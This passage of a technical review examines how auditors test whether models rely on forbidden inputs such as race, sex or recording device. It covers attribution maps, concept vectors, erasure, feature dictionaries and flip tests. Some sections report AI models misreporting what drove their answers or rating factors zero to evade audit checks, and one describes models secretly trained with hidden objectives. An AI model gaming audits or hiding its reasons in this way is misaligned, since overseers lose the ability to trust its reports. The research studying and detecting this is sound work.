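A concentrated attribution can be just as ambiguous. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, which appears in the same part of the X-ray as the lung. If the attribution map highlights that area, the model may be responding to either the collapsed lung or the tube used to treat it.

Comparing attribution maps between groups doesn't settle whether a model uses a forbidden concept. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) uses SHAP to check whether a chest X-ray model's attributions differ by sex, age and race. Each image's SHAP values sum to its score minus a constant (completeness), so the average totals differ between groups exactly as much as the average scores do and add nothing to a comparison of scores. If the attributions fall in different places, the groups may simply have different diseases.

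### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, attribute a network's output to concepts instead of pixels. A network processes an image in layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. Their method, TCAV, examines one layer at a time:

1. Collect examples of the concept, such as 30 X-rays with chest tubes, and a set of random X-rays.
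2. Train a linear classifier to separate the activations of the two sets. The direction perpendicular to its boundary is the concept activation vector, v.
3. For each image in a class of interest, such as collapsed lungs, calculate the slope of the class's output h along v, which is ∇h · v.
4. The TCAV score is the share of these images with a positive slope.
5. Repeat this, typically 500 times, with different random images, and test whether the average score differs from 0.5.

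If the average is close to 0.5, the test finds no connection between the concept and the class. But suppose half the images come from portable machines, and a tube raises the output in those images and lowers it in the rest. The score is then 0.5, although erasing the tube would change the output for every image. This is the same cancellation as in the XOR example, but across images.

TCAV also uses slopes, so it can miss a concept whose effect has levelled off. If the output is already as high as it can go, slightly reducing the tube concept may not change it, even though removing the concept entirely would. TCAV can also miss a concept if the linear classifier fails to find the right direction, or if no such direction exists.

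A positive result can also mislead. The score counts only the signs of the slopes, so even a tiny effect scores 1 if it is always positive. The vector may also capture whatever else distinguishes the two sets of images. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes. If patients with tubes are sicker, a "tube" vector may partly represent sickness.

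### Reading a concept is not using it

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a concept from a network's activations. Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained to detect disease, froze all but its last layer, and trained a new last layer to predict race. This probe reached an AUROC of 0.86 for Black patients. The network's activations carry information about race, but the diagnoses may not depend on it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) found that a probe's high accuracy does not mean a language model uses the probed information for its main task.

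Other evidence suggests that diagnostic networks may make little use of race. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) describes earlier work in which single-disease X-ray models encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. Because the ImageNet network could not have learned a link between race and lung disease, the paper infers that the diagnostic models learned to use race as a shortcut only slightly, if at all.

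A network could use a concept even if a linear probe fails to detect it. Suppose a layer has two activations, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the concept is present when they agree. No linear probe can do better than guessing, but the network's next layer could easily compute whether they agree.

Even a perfect probe could show at most that a layer's activations are statistically independent of the concept. If the output depends only on those activations, it is also independent of the concept. This establishes demographic parity but not functional non-use. The first section described a model that reads a group flag and a coin toss and returns 1 when they differ. If a network computes this in an early layer and passes on only the result, later layers carry no information about the group, but changing anyone's group would still reverse their score.

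### Removing the concept

If reading a concept isn't using it, the natural next step is to delete the concept and see whether the output changes. *Amnesic Probing* does this by training a linear probe, removing the direction it relies on, and repeating. *LEACE* (2023) does it in one step, with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations. For activations E with average μ and covariance Σ, and a yes/no concept Z, the new activations are

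E′ = E − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (E − μ)

where P projects onto the direction Σ^(−1/2) Cov(E, Z). In words, the method rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and equally spread, removes the one direction in which the groups' averages differ, and undoes the rescaling. Afterwards both groups have the same average activations, and no linear classifier can beat a constant guess on the data used to fit the method. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, point out that a linear probe trained on those data must therefore have an AUROC of 0.5. An auditor who reports this as a finding has only confirmed the arithmetic.

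The problem arises when the forbidden concept is correlated with what the network is supposed to detect. He and colleagues study this with collapsed lungs and chest tubes. Suppose, for example, that half the patients have a tube, and that 80% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 20% of those without one. Suppose also that one activation records the diagnosis and another records the tube.

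| Collapsed lung | Tube | Share of patients | Activations before | Activations after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 40% | 1, 1 | 0.7, 0.5 |
| yes | no | 10% | 1, 0 | 1.3, 0.5 |
| no | yes | 10% | 0, 1 | −0.3, 0.5 |
| no | no | 40% | 0, 0 | 0.3, 0.5 |

LEACE sets the second activation to 0.5 for everyone. To remove the first activation's correlation with the tube, it also lowers that activation by 0.3 for patients with a tube and raises it by 0.3 for the rest. The first activation now averages 0.5 in both groups, so a linear probe can't detect the tube. But this activation, which used to record only the diagnosis, now also depends on the tube. Among patients with a collapsed lung, it is 0.7 for those with a tube and 1.3 for those without.

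An auditor who watches for changes in the output can now make both kinds of error. A network that outputs the first activation uses only the diagnosis, but the auditor would falsely accuse it because erasing the tube changes its output for every patient. Another network outputs the first activation minus 0.6 times the second, which penalizes every patient with a tube. Erasure changes none of its outputs, so the auditor would falsely clear it. For a patient with a collapsed lung and a tube, for example, the output is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 before erasure and 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 after.

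LEACE leaves the second network's outputs unchanged because their average is the same with and without a tube. In general, when the rest of the network is linear, LEACE leaves the outputs unchanged if and only if the two groups have equal average outputs. An auditor could check whether they do by computing the two averages.

Erasing a concept with LEACE can also fail to reveal that a non-linear network uses it. In the example of two activations that either agree or disagree, the group averages are already equal, so LEACE changes nothing. The outputs stay the same even if the network depends entirely on whether the activations agree.

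He and colleagues prove that the conflict in the table is unavoidable. If a concept and a task are associated, no method can make the concept linearly unreadable both overall and within each diagnosis while preserving any linear signal for the task. In tests on 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, the erased concept remained readable among people with the same task label in all four networks. In X-rays, tubes remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. He and colleagues propose a variant of LEACE that removes only the differences within each diagnosis. In the example above, this variant would leave the first activation unchanged, so it would pass the network that uses only the diagnosis and flag the one that penalizes tubes.

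Results for other erasure methods are similar. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) reports that many methods that pass a linear test leave substantial information about the concept that non-linear probes can recover. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) offers a guarantee against non-linear readers too, but only under ideal conditions, including exact statistical independence from the concept. Erasing a concept in one layer also leaves any copies that reach the output by another route, such as a connection that skips that layer.

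### Attribution to learned features

Unlike TCAV, probes and erasure, a sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples of the concept. It is a second network that learns to express each list of activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. People or language models then name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. An auditor can treat the features as inputs, compute their attributions, and check whether any feature named after race has a large attribution.

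Even if no feature in the dictionary represents the forbidden concept, the concept may be in the part of the activations that the dictionary misses. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, trained dictionaries of 65,536 features, each shared by four language models. The dictionaries missed 31% to 53% of the variance in those models' activations. When Wu and Che fitted them to new models, they missed 59% for Mistral and 73% for Qwen. A dictionary trained for a single model may miss less. For the original four models, replacing the activations with the dictionary's version changed the predicted next words fairly little, so much of the missing variance may be unimportant. But that result is an average over ordinary text, so it could miss the effect of a concept that matters only in loan applications.

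Feature names can also be misleading. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) found that different concepts produce overlapping ranges of activation in a single feature, much as they do in ordinary neurons. A feature named "neighbourhood" might therefore also respond to race.

Wu and Che's reference feature atlas trains a second dictionary on whatever the shared one fails to reproduce in the new model. To test it, they secretly trained Mistral and Qwen to promote things such as a fictional dessert brand. The second dictionary's top-ranked feature matched the planted objective in all six runs, and intervening on the planted mechanism stopped the promotion. On Mistral, the only model where they compared methods, an ordinary sparse autoencoder did not rank the objective first, so an auditor relying on it could have missed the planted objective.

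The atlas is less suited to certifying that a model doesn't use race. It is good at finding what a model has that the reference models lack, but all of these models presumably represent race.

### Changing the association instead of the activations

*PhysioTRACE* (Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues, September 2026) measures reliance on a forbidden concept by its effect on predictions. The paper considers encoders, networks that turn a heart or brain recording into a list of activations. A developer adds a simple linear classifier, called a head, to make the diagnosis. The forbidden concept is how the recording was made, such as the device used.

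The main test used 8,888 heart recordings from two devices at one site. With one device 82% of the recordings were normal, and with the other only 29%, so a head could do well by recognizing the device. The audit has four steps:

1. Recover: train a probe to read the device from the activations.
2. Stress: fit one head to the data as they are, and a control head to data reweighted so that device and diagnosis are unrelated. Then reweight the test recordings to reverse the association, so that the device that used to go with normal hearts now goes with abnormal ones. The "excess vulnerability" is how much more AUROC the first head loses than the control head.
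3. Intervene: find the direction that best separates the devices among patients with the same diagnosis, remove it, and repeat the stress test with the same heads.
4. Verify: compare the improvement with that from removing random directions, and measure the loss of ordinary accuracy.

The audit reports no reliance if the excess vulnerability is below 0.01 or statistically indistinguishable from zero. If it finds reliance, it certifies the removal as a remedy only if the removal reduces the vulnerability more than each of 100 random removals and the lower 95% bound on the change in ordinary AUROC is at least −0.01.

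| | ECGFounder | CLEF-Small |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for reading the device within a diagnosis | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Excess vulnerability | 0.023 | 0.060 |
| Excess vulnerability after removal | 0.002 | 0.022 |
| Change in ordinary AUROC | −0.004 | −0.039 |
| Lower 95% bound on that change | −0.006 | −0.044 |
| Remedy | certified | refused |

The device is easier to decode from ECGFounder, but the head on CLEF-Small relies on it more than twice as much, so ranking the encoders with a probe would have led an auditor to focus on the wrong one.

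For ECGFounder, removing one direction eliminated 91% of the excess vulnerability with almost no loss of accuracy. For CLEF-Small, removing one direction eliminated 63%, more than any of the random removals, but that direction also carried information about the diagnosis, so accuracy fell too far. In a third test, which used two devices with almost the same mix of diagnoses, the excess vulnerability was 0.00007 and the audit reported no reliance.

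Mussabayeva and colleagues also checked the audit on brain recordings with a shortcut they had created. A technician measures brain signals against a reference electrode, and software can recompute the recording for a different reference. The researchers trained a head on data in which one reference was associated with abnormal recordings. For one normal recording, the head's predicted probability of abnormality was 0.759 with that reference and 0.140 and 0.185 with the other two. They could run this flip test for a concept because they knew exactly how the same recording would look with a different reference. The test isn't possible for race because nobody knows exactly how a patient's data would look if the patient's race were different.

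We can't conclude that the hardware caused the heart results, because the hospital also used the two devices at different times and for different patients. A head that saw only age, sex and recording year had an excess vulnerability of 0.061. The verdict of no reliance rests on comparing the head with a control head, so it would miss any use of device information that both share. The tests also cover only linear heads.

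### Asking the model what mattered

Language models can be asked directly how important each factor was to their answers. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) had five models answer questions and rate each factor's importance from 0 to 1. The researchers then changed one factor at a time and recorded how often the answer changed.

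In one question, Helen and John both get hard math problems in an interview for an engineering job. Helen does badly, but John does well and gets the job. Asked who is good at math, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "John".

| Factor | Importance according to the model | Share of changes that altered the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (gender) | 0.0 | 1 |
| Behaviour | 1.0 | 0 |
| Context | 0.7 | 0 |
| Qualifications | 0.0 | 1 |
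| Framing of the question | 0.1 | 1 |

The model gave gender zero importance although changing it altered the answer. Zhang and colleagues call this demographic suppression, but an unbiased model would probably have changed its answer too. Their test swaps the two people's identities, and only the names convey gender in this question, so after the swap Helen is presumably the one who did well and "Helen" becomes the correct answer. Replacing Helen with another man would have been a cleaner test. The model also gave behaviour zero importance, which is strange because the candidates' performance is the only evidence about who is good at math.

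The paper's main result doesn't depend on this case. If an auditor can't check every factor and concentrates on those the model rates as important, the model can avoid a check by rating a factor zero. An honest rating that gets checked can still lower the model's score, because the auditor's estimate is noisy. If a factor changes the answer half the time and the auditor tries three changes, even an honest rating has an expected squared error of 0.083. In a simulation, an agent that maximized its score rated 36.9% of factors as zero to avoid checks. When the auditor allocated 10% of the checks regardless of the ratings, about 98% of the agent's reports were truthful. Real models followed these incentives reliably only when the researchers showed them the expected rewards. An auditor should still check race regardless of how the model rates it.

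### Editing race and gender inside hiring models

A model's written reasoning can be as unhelpful as its ratings. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models résumés that differed only in signs of race or gender. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet recommended interviews for Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. The model's reasoning never mentioned race or gender in the 63 cases where the decision flipped.

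They then edited the activations of four open models. From a separate set of artificial prompts, they calculated the average activations for Black and White people, and took the rescaled difference as a direction u. They did the same for gender. At every layer and every word, the edit replaces the activations v with

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

where b is halfway between the two groups' averages along u. If White applicants average 3 along u and Black applicants average 1, the edit moves everyone to 2.

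The edit reduced the gap in interview rates between groups from as much as 12 percentage points to less than 2.5 in every case, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the only sign of race was membership of a college's alumni network, such as that of Morehouse, a historically Black college. The researchers had derived the direction from other prompts with other signs of race, so this is good evidence that something linked to race had been driving the decisions. The direction could still include things that correlate with race, such as a college's prestige.

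A small gap after editing doesn't certify that a model isn't using race, because a model that favours Black candidates for some jobs and White candidates for others can have no overall gap. The gap may also be larger with other prompts. Before editing, the same four models had gaps below 2 points in a simple test with instructions not to discriminate. Adding a real company's name, location and description of its culture raised Mistral's gap from 2 points to 11.

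Other edits have been more fragile. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, found a set of directions that encode race in a model's decisions about university admissions. Averaging applicants' activations along these directions reduced bias in admissions and also in hiring. But the method could fail when the researchers reworded the admissions prompt or stated the applicant's race outright.

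Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, look for bias that doesn't reach the output. They found a direction for expertise by comparing sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with sentences from beginners. Adding this direction to the activations of Gemma-2-2B raised its hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 24.8%. They also report that stating a user's race or gender shifts the activations along this direction, even when the complexity of the model's answers stays the same. If so, a test of the outputs could miss a bias that appears in other tasks. But one caption reports no significant differences by gender or race, which is hard to reconcile with the text. Their intervention also changed expertise rather than race, so it does not establish that a candidate's race affects hiring through this direction.

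The strongest evidence of use still comes from changing the application and seeing whether the decision changes. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested 29 models on generated candidates for 177 occupations. Models with post-training, which adapts a model to human preferences, chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones. They chose disabled candidates 6% less often. In one model, Olmo-3-32B, the researchers also measured how post-training changed each attribute's push towards hiring at each layer. By the last layer, the push had risen by 0.440 for Black candidates and 0.267 for women, and fallen by 0.083 for disabled candidates. All three changes were close to zero in the early layers, so an auditor who read only those layers would have missed them.

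## How often do attributions find forbidden cues that are known to be there?

Nobody knows in advance what a deployed network uses, so nobody can say how often audits of such networks are right. Researchers therefore plant a cue. They add something irrelevant to the training images, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of every X-ray with one diagnosis, and train a network on those images. After checking that the network depends on the tag, they test whether an attribution map highlights it, or whether a person reading the map notices it.

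### Planting a cue and checking that the network uses it

The check is necessary because a network may ignore the cue and learn the real task, as Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Do Explanations Explain?*. A strong correlation between the cue and the label doesn't show that the network uses the cue. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied networks that judge whether one sentence contradicts another. In the training data, words like "never" often appear when the sentences contradict each other. The researchers edited such cues out of the sentences while preserving the meaning. Nine of ten cues affected the predictions of the network BERT, but only six affected those of RoBERTa, which was trained on the same data.

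In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether networks relied on a cue by adding it to images. In one task, networks estimated children's bone age from hand X-rays, and the researchers had pasted a tag onto all training images of children before puberty. They then took untagged images that a network had placed in an older group, added the tag, and counted how often the network's answer switched to "pre-puberty". They also used a pattern of stripes and a blurred background as cues, and knee X-ray grading and dog breed recognition as tasks. A network counted as reliant on a cue if adding it switched the answer more than 85% of the time, and as sound if every cue switched the answer less than 10% of the time.

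In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) built datasets in which only an added cue could predict the label. They randomly labeled photographs of two similar bird species, then altered only the images with one of the labels, for example by adding a watermark. Because the birds no longer predicted the label, a network with over 95% accuracy on new images had to get almost all of that accuracy from the watermark. Nearly all the attribution should therefore fall in the altered area.

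### When the auditor knows the cue

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks this way, using watermarks, blurring, noise, and changes in brightness or hue. Seventy of them exceeded 95% accuracy. SHAP did best of the five attribution methods, but when the altered area covered 40% of the image, SHAP placed only 69% of its attribution there on average. Random attribution would have placed 40% there. SHAP also did worse on watermarks in smaller type, which people most need help finding.

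The results for text were poorer. The researchers gave beer reviews random labels and changed every article to "the" in reviews with one label and to "a" in the rest. The network reached 97% accuracy. Its attention weights, which people often read as attributions, determine how much each word contributes to its summary of a review. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, so the weights would not have revealed that the network's predictions depended entirely on the articles.

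Attributions to concepts can fail too. *Hide and Seek* (2026) reports a planted-cue test in which one method gave real concepts larger attributions as the network relied on them less.

Adebayo and colleagues also measured false alarms. They scored each map on its visual similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the cue, with 1 meaning identical. The table gives the results for images with a tag.

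| Task | Integrated Gradients, reliant network | Integrated Gradients, sound network | Gradient, reliant network | Gradient, sound network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Knee | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dog breeds | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

For dog breeds, the maps highlighted the tag about equally whether or not the network relied on it. Every method performed poorly on the blurred background, even though the researchers knew what to look for.

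The absolute values in the table mean little. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues applied the same scale to small synthetic images in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) and found that maps of pure noise scored 0.965. The comparison between reliant and sound networks is more informative.

### Do attribution maps just highlight whatever stands out?

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, suggest an explanation for the false alarms. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of 9,600 photographs. In the first version, 80% of dog photos and 20% of cat photos had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each did, and in the third, none did. Networks trained on the first version learned to use the watermark, and their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where it was equally common among cats and dogs. Networks trained on the second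 version scored 0.89 whether or not the watermark was more common on dogs in the test images.

The researchers then applied five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, and measured how much attribution fell on the watermarked area. The presence of a watermark in the image explained over 45% of the variation in this measure, while whether the network had learned to use the watermark explained at most 3%. The methods gave the watermark large attributions even for networks trained without any watermarked images. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't depend on the network.

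Watermarks received much less attribution when the researchers encoded bright pixels as low numbers. This is unsurprising for Integrated Gradients, which multiplies each pixel's average gradient by its distance from the baseline, usually black.

These attributions may be correct about functional use, because an image network's output depends at least slightly on almost every pixel. But an auditor wants to know whether the watermark makes the network output "dog", and the maps didn't show that. The signs of the attributions might have helped, since a watermark that the network uses as evidence for "dog" should raise the "dog" score, but Clark and colleagues used only absolute values.

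### The horse tag and the hospital markers

One of the most famous successes of attribution also involves a watermark. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, recount how heat maps showed that an image classifier recognized horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photographs. Clark and colleagues question this discovery because, when they ran the same method with the same settings, it highlighted watermarks whether or not the network had learned to use them.

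The team that found the tag in 2019, led by Sebastian Lapuschkin, also pasted it onto a picture of a car, and the classifier then labeled the car a horse. This is strong evidence, independent of the heat maps, that the classifier used the tag.

Delzer and Bender also describe a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from markers that differed between hospitals. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the markers helped predict it. The network tended to do worse on X-rays from hospitals outside its training data, as expected if it relied on them. This is weaker confirmation than pasting a tag, because differences in patients and equipment could also explain the worse performance.

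### When nobody knows what to look for

In both cases, the cue was visible in the images people examined, but an auditor may see only images without it. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognize sheep by a planted patch. When it misclassified an image without the patch, the heat-map method Grad-CAM could not reveal the cause, because there was no patch to highlight. Zhou and colleagues found that attribution maps often detect the presence of a watermark better than its absence, although a network can rely on either.

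Adebayo and colleagues also tested human readers. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, which average the gradient over noisy copies of the image. Others saw TCAV scores for concepts, or the training images that most influenced the prediction, or only the predictions. The researchers warned half the groups about possible cues. The table shows the median ratings.

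| What participants saw | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Reliant network, no warning | Reliant network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that participants rejected the reliant network only when they had both a warning and TCAV scores. This slightly understates the effect of SmoothGrad, which lowered the median rating of the reliant network from 4 to 3 even without a warning. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and an auditor who is undecided about the network has not detected its dependence on the planted cue.

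Attribution heat maps may contain more information than people can see. Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 networks that relied on a planted cue and 100 that didn't, then trained a classifier to tell from a single heat map which kind of network had produced it. On maps from new networks, the classifier was right 80% of the time when the cue was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for faint noise, compared with 50% for guessing. It was often right even when the map came from an image that didn't contain the cue.

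This result is encouraging for attribution, but it doesn't give auditors a usable method. The classifier learned from 70 networks known to rely on the cue in question and 70 known not to, and an auditor who can't name the cue can't train such networks.

### Bias in text classifiers

In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested attributions on biases that hate-speech classifiers had learned without anyone planting them. To measure bias, they swapped the words for one group with those for another, such as "black" and "white", and recorded how much the classifier's probability changed. They then checked whether this change was larger for comments in which a group word had a large attribution. The table shows some of the correlations for race.

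| Method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (delete the word), absolute value | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Gradient, size only | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Integrated Gradients, size only | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients, signed average | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |

A network represents each word as a list of numbers, each with its own attribution. Averaging these attributions with their signs lets positive and negative values cancel, which may explain why this did worse than averaging only their sizes. KernelSHAP, the most common choice in audits of tabular data, was almost useless for Qwen3-4B.

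One of their results supports treating a low attribution as some evidence that a model makes little use of a cue. They sorted 4,000 of Qwen3-4B's predictions by the size of the gradient for group words. Swapping the group changed the probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the upper half and 0.09 points in the lower half. This may be partly because neither small changes nor swaps have much effect when a model is almost certain. They also knew which words to check, although for gender their methods worked nearly as well with only a few pronouns as with the full list of 222 words for each gender.

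Attributions were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models. Ranking models by the average attribution of group words in a few hundred comments did not consistently give the same order as ranking them by the effect of swapping those words in the same comments, whichever attribution method was used. A developer therefore can't use a lower average attribution to show that a new model is less biased than the old one.

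Wang and colleagues found that training a model to have small attributions for group words often reduced its bias. But when the training penalized gradients, Integrated Gradients became less able to detect the bias that remained. Occlusion was much less affected.

They also ran a small study in which six people read 48 comments with attributions and rated how much each prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. The ratings correlated with the effect of swapping at 0.43 for the absolute version of occlusion and 0.25 for KernelSHAP. Participants found the absolute version of gradient multiplied by input the easiest to interpret, but its correlation was just 0.12. Nobody rated the predictions without attributions, so the study can't show how much the attributions helped.

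### Which hiring decisions did the forbidden inputs change?

In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) asks whether attributions can identify the individual decisions that forbidden inputs changed. As a stand-in for a hiring model, he trained a logistic regression on census data to predict high income, with sex, race and an age flag among its inputs. When he replaced these three inputs with fixed values and reran the model, the decision changed for 8.0% of people.

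Barach first tried to identify these people using the forbidden inputs' share of the total attribution. This gave an AUROC of 0.265, much worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The share misleads. Suppose a model adds up points and accepts applicants with at least 3. One woman gets 3.2 points for her qualifications and loses 0.4 for her sex, so the model rejects her at 2.8 but would have accepted an equally qualified man. Sex accounts for 0.4 of the 3.6 points of attribution, or 11%. Another woman gets 0.4 points for her qualifications and loses 0.4 for her sex. The model would reject her even if she were a man, but sex accounts for half of the attribution. The share is largest for people whose qualifications contribute little, and they are often far from the threshold.

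Barach describes this as a failure of raw attribution size, but he tested only the share. In the example, both women have an attribution of −0.4 for sex. Anyone who also knows their scores can work out that only the first would have got the job if she had been a man.

His preferred signal, the size of the change in score after the replacement, achieved an AUROC of 0.963. This is not independent evidence that the signal works, because the same replacement defines which decisions changed, and an auditor who has run it already knows which ones did. The paper describes the replacement values as those of the privileged groups, but it is then unclear why only 0.9% of people went from rejection to acceptance while 7.1% went from acceptance to rejection.

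To explain a decision, Barach fits a linear model to the audited model's scores and reports the linear model's terms. Such a stand-in can hide the audited model's bias. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that how accurately simple models imitate complex ones differed between groups by up to 7%. If a model scores women 10 points lower than men, and the stand-in overestimates women's scores by 10 points on average, the stand-in will look fair.

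### A tabular benchmark without an overall winner

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, compares five attribution methods on synthetic data with 20 inputs, most of them irrelevant to the outcome. One is the paper's own method, which multiplies the gradient by the input after filtering out directions in which the model rarely varies. Another is LIME, which fits a linear model around each case. The table shows how much attribution went to the irrelevant inputs.

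| Task | Equal attribution to all inputs | AGOP-IxG | SHAP | Integrated Gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 75% | 7% | 16% | 25% | 17% |
| Nonlinear, few useful inputs | 75% | 24% | 41% | 45% | 62% |
| Interactions | 70% | 40% | 50% | 53% | 63% |

On the interaction task, SHAP gives half the attribution to inputs that play no part in the formula that generated the data. The networks may still have used some of these inputs, because on the two harder tasks they fitted their training data perfectly, including random errors in the labels. Changing those inputs and rerunning the networks would have shown whether they did.

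AGOP-IxG had the lowest share on every task, but LIME was better at picking out the most important inputs on the linear task. On real data, Katakam removed the inputs that each method ranked highest, retrained the network and measured the loss of accuracy. Integrated Gradients did best on census incomes, where AGOP-IxG came last. LIME did best on credit-card defaults, where Integrated Gradients came fourth of five, but all the differences were small. Because this test retrains the network, it measures which inputs a new network needs, which may differ from those the original used.

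### Why a clean attribution is weaker evidence

A large attribution gives an auditor something to test. Suppose half of 100 networks rely on a forbidden cue, and an auditor reading attribution maps suspects 30 of those and 20 of the others. The auditor can distinguish the two groups by editing the suspected cue out of some images and rerunning the networks. The false alarms take some time to rule out, but the findings that remain are sound. The other 50 networks have clean maps, although 20 of them rely on the cue. If the auditor doesn't know what the cue might be, they can't edit it out to test these networks, so those 20 pass the audit.

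Comparing attribution maps across many images can help find forbidden cues. According to *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), most searches for such cues examine one image at a time, without statistical tests across the whole data set. Spectral Relevance Analysis groups similar attribution maps, so maps that highlight a tag in the same corner of many photographs may form their own cluster, even if nobody suspected that cue. But Delzer and Bender found that the method struggled with complex cues, and with data in which very few images broke the link between the cue and the label.

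## What evidence can certify that an input is not used?

A lender can guarantee that its model makes no functional use of a column by deleting the column. Proxies for it remain, and Hansen and Loftus point out that tools that show only the effects of a model's explicit inputs may not uncover them.

An auditor who can inspect the model's internals can sometimes get the same guarantee for a column that the model still receives. If no tree in an ensemble splits on sex, or if every weight leading out of a neural network's sex input is zero, the model does not use that column. Most models trained with a sex column will not pass this check, and the auditor then has to find out how much the column matters.

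### Flip tests on a random sample

In a flip test, the auditor changes only the forbidden attribute and checks whether the output changes. Suppose a share p of applicants would get a different decision if the form recorded the other sex. The chance that a random sample of n applicants includes none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is about 5% when n = 3,000 and p = 0.1%, so an auditor who sees no decision change in 3,000 random cases can say with 95% confidence that p is at most about 0.1%.

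This limit is approximately 3/n, so 300 clean cases give a limit of 1% and 30,000 give 0.01%. A single changed decision in 3,000 cases raises the limit to about 0.16% and proves that the model uses the attribute.

The limit applies only to the population the auditor sampled. If 1% of applicants belong to a small ethnic group, a sample of 3,000 contains about 30 of them. Even if all 30 cases are clean, up to about 10% of that group could still be affected, so the auditor should draw a separate sample from each group that matters.

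Comparing scores is stricter than comparing decisions. With the lender who subtracts 0.3 from women's scores, a flip test changes every applicant's score but changes the decision only for people near the cut-off. If the attribute has several values, the auditor should try all of them. If the model's answers vary at random, as a language model's often do, the auditor has to run each version of the input several times.

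Finding no changed decisions in a sample doesn't prove functional non-use. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) examines 25 small networks, including eight that predict how a bank's customers will respond to marketing. In each of 100 rounds, the researchers drew 100 people from the data, changed the protected attribute at random and counted the changed decisions. The overall rate of changed decisions was 0% for four of the bank networks. The researchers then ran a directed search, which records the path a case takes through the network and uses a constraint solver to find an input that would take a different path. In each of the four networks, the search found inputs for which changing age changed the decision.

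These results are compatible because finding no changes in roughly 10,000 draws is still consistent with a true rate of about 0.03%, and the search can also construct customers unlike anyone in the data. A regulator who cares about real customers may reasonably accept the clean sample, but it isn't enough for a developer who has promised that the model never uses age.

### Searching around one case

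A yes/no flag has only one alternative value, but an age or an income has many. For inputs like these, Bilodeau and colleagues propose a test of whether raising the input by up to δ in one case leaves the score unchanged or moves it by at least ε somewhere in that range. The test queries the model at n random values in the range and reports that the input is used if any of them changes the score. It assumes a known limit, L, on how much the score can change per unit of the input.

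A model that ignores the input in this range never triggers a report, so the specificity is 1. Bilodeau and colleagues give the sensitivity as

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

The score can't jump, so if it has moved by ε at some value, it must also have moved at every value less than ε/L away. Those values form an interval of length 2ε/L, and each query lands in it with probability 2ε/(Lδ).

If several inputs can change together, this chance is raised to the power of the number of inputs, so the cost grows exponentially. Bilodeau and colleagues consider ten inputs, such as ten pixels of a watermark, with L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. Each query then has a chance of 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500. They conclude that roughly 20,000 queries give a sensitivity of over 90%. (By their formula, 20,000 queries give 88%, and 90% takes about 22,000.)

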